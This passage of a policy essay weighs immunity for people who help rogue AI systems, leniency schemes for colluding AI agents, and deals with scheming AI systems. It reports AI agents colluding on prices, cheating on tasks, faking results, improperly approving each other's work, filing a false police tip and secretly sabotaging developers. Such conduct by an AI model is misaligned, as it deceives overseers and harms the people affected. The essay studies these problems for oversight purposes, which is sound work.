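A rule has to be public before accomplices can rely on it, but people who haven't yet agreed to help will learn about it too. In the illustration, somebody who thinks ahead would refuse to help if there were no immunity, because silence afterwards is worth −20. If immunity is certain and remains available until the authorities are about to catch him, he can help, stay silent and confess only if they come close. He then has a 0.6 chance of keeping the 20 and a 0.4 chance of giving it up and losing 5, which is worth 10 on average, so the promise of immunity gives him a reason to help.

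Closing the offer once an investigation begins removes this advantage. The helper would then lose 5 by reporting straight away or 20 on average by staying silent, so he refuses to help. A short deadline for reporting has a similar effect. But under either rule, a helper who missed the chance because he panicked for a week would have as much reason to stay silent as if there had been no offer. The state could reduce this problem by offering a reduced sentence after the deadline.

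The helper must also give up his pay. If he could keep the 20 and report immediately, he would end up 15 better off than if he had refused. Even if he gives up his pay, a reward of more than 5 would let him profit by helping an AI in order to report it, as some laboratory players apparently did with cartels. One answer is to reward only innocent witnesses and recruits who report before they have done anything, and to give guilty helpers immunity alone. But immunity alone may not persuade a helper to report if he expects large profits from staying silent.

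Buccirossi and Spagnolo's warning about bribes may also apply here. A person who works for an AI before being paid can't sue it if it withholds his wages. Immunity would let him threaten to report it, so he might trust it more and be more willing to take the job. The threat works only if the risk of exposure affects the system's behaviour, in which case that risk might also discourage the system from recruiting people at all.

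Legislators could further limit the danger by denying immunity to people who organised the scheme or recruited others, as Ukraine's rule on terrorist groups does, and by denying it for killings and other grave crimes. If an AI system organised the scheme, excluding ringleaders would weaken the race to come forward less than it does between two builders, since every human helper might still qualify.

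### AI agents that report one another

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose leniency for AI agents rather than for human helpers. They consider groups of agents that cooperate in ways their operators don't want, for instance to raise prices. The first agent to leave such an arrangement and hand over its records would be spared, while the others would lose reward points, access to tools or the right to take part. Operators could also assign some agents to watch the rest and give them a bounty for each report that a human or an automated overseer confirms.

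Idowu and colleagues describe a rule by Banerjee for programs that set prices. The operator guarantees the revenue of the first program to cut its price, but pays only if the others punish that program by cutting theirs. Each program therefore does better by leaving the cartel first, and if the rule works as intended, prices fall without the operator having to pay.

The proposal faces problems with AI agents that are less serious with human helpers. A technician can give investigators messages and bank records and answer questions in court, while an agent may offer only a summary or a probability, which is hard to check. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* describes an agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 that filled in an online police form and falsely claimed to have seen someone who matched a suspect's description.

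Agents also lack a stable identity. An operator can easily copy, alter or restart one, so it is unclear whether a penalty or a record of past offences should carry over to the new version. And an agent that has learned by trial and error to keep prices high may have no knowledge of a cartel to confess. Idowu and colleagues add that agents might file false reports against competitors, take turns collecting rewards, or punish agents that report.

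Experiments show that some agents report others, but not that leniency would make them do so. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave agents coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. In a third of the teams, a scripted teammate admitted to cheating. About 30 per cent of the agents in those teams mentioned this in their final report, and telling them that a human auditor read the team's chat made no reliable difference. Two Claude models reported the teammate 87 to 97 per cent of the time, and the five other models 0 to 20 per cent, though one of those five never read the confession. The Claude models never cheated themselves, so they resembled innocent witnesses more than accomplices.

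RBC-Ukraine's *"Гаряча лінія" для штучного інтелекту*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which one of 100 agents found a way to fake results on math problems. The trick spread to other agents, but those that raised the alarm eventually outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a few considered raising the alarm, but none did.

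Leniency also assumes that penalties change behaviour. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work and had fallen into approving it without the evidence their instructions required. When agents lost 10 points for each improper approval, two of the three models still approved improperly almost every time. The third did so in 66 per cent of rounds, compared with 83 per cent without the penalty, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor's message naming the violation reduced the third model's rate to 19 per cent but had much less effect on the others. Erasing both agents' memory stopped the behaviour in every case.

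Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation with the opposite result, in which simpler pricing programs colluded less as the penalty rose and hardly at all when it was large. Those programs learned from the penalty over many rounds, which may explain the difference. Either way, leniency is most useful against people because the state cannot reset or retrain them, whereas an operator can do both to an agent.

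Reports by agents could still make immunity for people more effective. If they raised a lone helper's chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.6, the trust he needs in the state would fall from 0.85 to 0.65. However, false reports would add to investigators' work, since they would have to pursue innocent people as well.

### Offers to the AI systems themselves

Under other proposals, the developer would bargain with the AI system instead of its helpers. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have much chance of seizing control. The developer would offer to pay such a system for revealing its aims, ceasing to sabotage research or disclosing security weaknesses. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees would spend it as the system wished, provided this did no harm.

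The main difficulty is making the offer believable. Once the system has revealed its aims, the developer could break its promise and retrain the system. The system couldn't sue, because it isn't a legal person, and it might not remember the conversation. The technician is in a stronger position because he only needs the state not to punish him, and he could rely on a written promise in court.

Checking whether the system has kept its side of the deal may also take years. Redwood Research would hold back most of the payment until people had better tools for examining what a system had been trying to do. The earlier *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* likewise proposes paying later, on the expectation that checking and payment will be very cheap by then. A human helper who had lost his job in the meantime would find such a delay much harder to accept.

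Salib and Goldstein (2026) would go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* and give AI systems some legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property. They doubt that the threat of a fine would deter a system that already faces deletion, and hope that the system would have more to gain from trading with people. Schelling's argument about the right to be sued would then apply to AI systems too.

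A government could also offer amnesty to an AI system that had escaped its developer, if the system obeyed the law from then on. If the government made such offers to AI systems and their helpers at the same time, each might gain by exposing the other first. This would be closer to the race among cartel members to confess than immunity for a lone helper would be, but it would also give the system an official reason to gather evidence against people.

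### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The two sides disagree first about why a helper stays quiet. Immunity will do a lot to change that if he mainly fears prosecution, but little if he mainly wants the money, feels ashamed or supports the system. Researchers could reasonably start by interviewing people convicted of working for remote handlers, such as the Ukrainian recruits, and asking whether they knew about the exemption, whether they trusted it, and what else stopped them from reporting.

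They also disagree about whether immunity would expose more helpers than it recruited. An experiment could measure both effects by having an AI agent under the researchers' control offer participants money to break a rule at a charity's expense. One group would learn about immunity before deciding whether to help, a second only after helping, and a third never. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether immunity leads people to report, and comparing the first and second would show whether knowing about it in advance makes people more willing to help.

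The same experiment could test the other assumptions. Researchers could vary the chance that the promise of immunity is kept to see how much trust lone helpers need in practice. They could also tell some participants that other people were helping and let the rest think they were alone. If the first group reported no more often than the second, a race to report among strangers would look unlikely. As in the cartel experiments, the stakes would be small and nobody would risk prison, so the results would be more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how many people would report.

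Immunity would often be worth having for a lone helper if developers usually identified human helpers from their own records, but most helpers could safely ignore it if developers seldom did. Evidence from real investigations is needed to show how often developers identify helpers this way.

Judging how much an accomplice's report helps against a system that runs in many copies also requires real cases. Incident reports could record whether an accomplice came forward, what he told the developer that it hadn't already learned from its own records, and how much harm the system did afterwards. If developers could usually contain such systems without an accomplice's evidence, the state would have little reason to grant him immunity.
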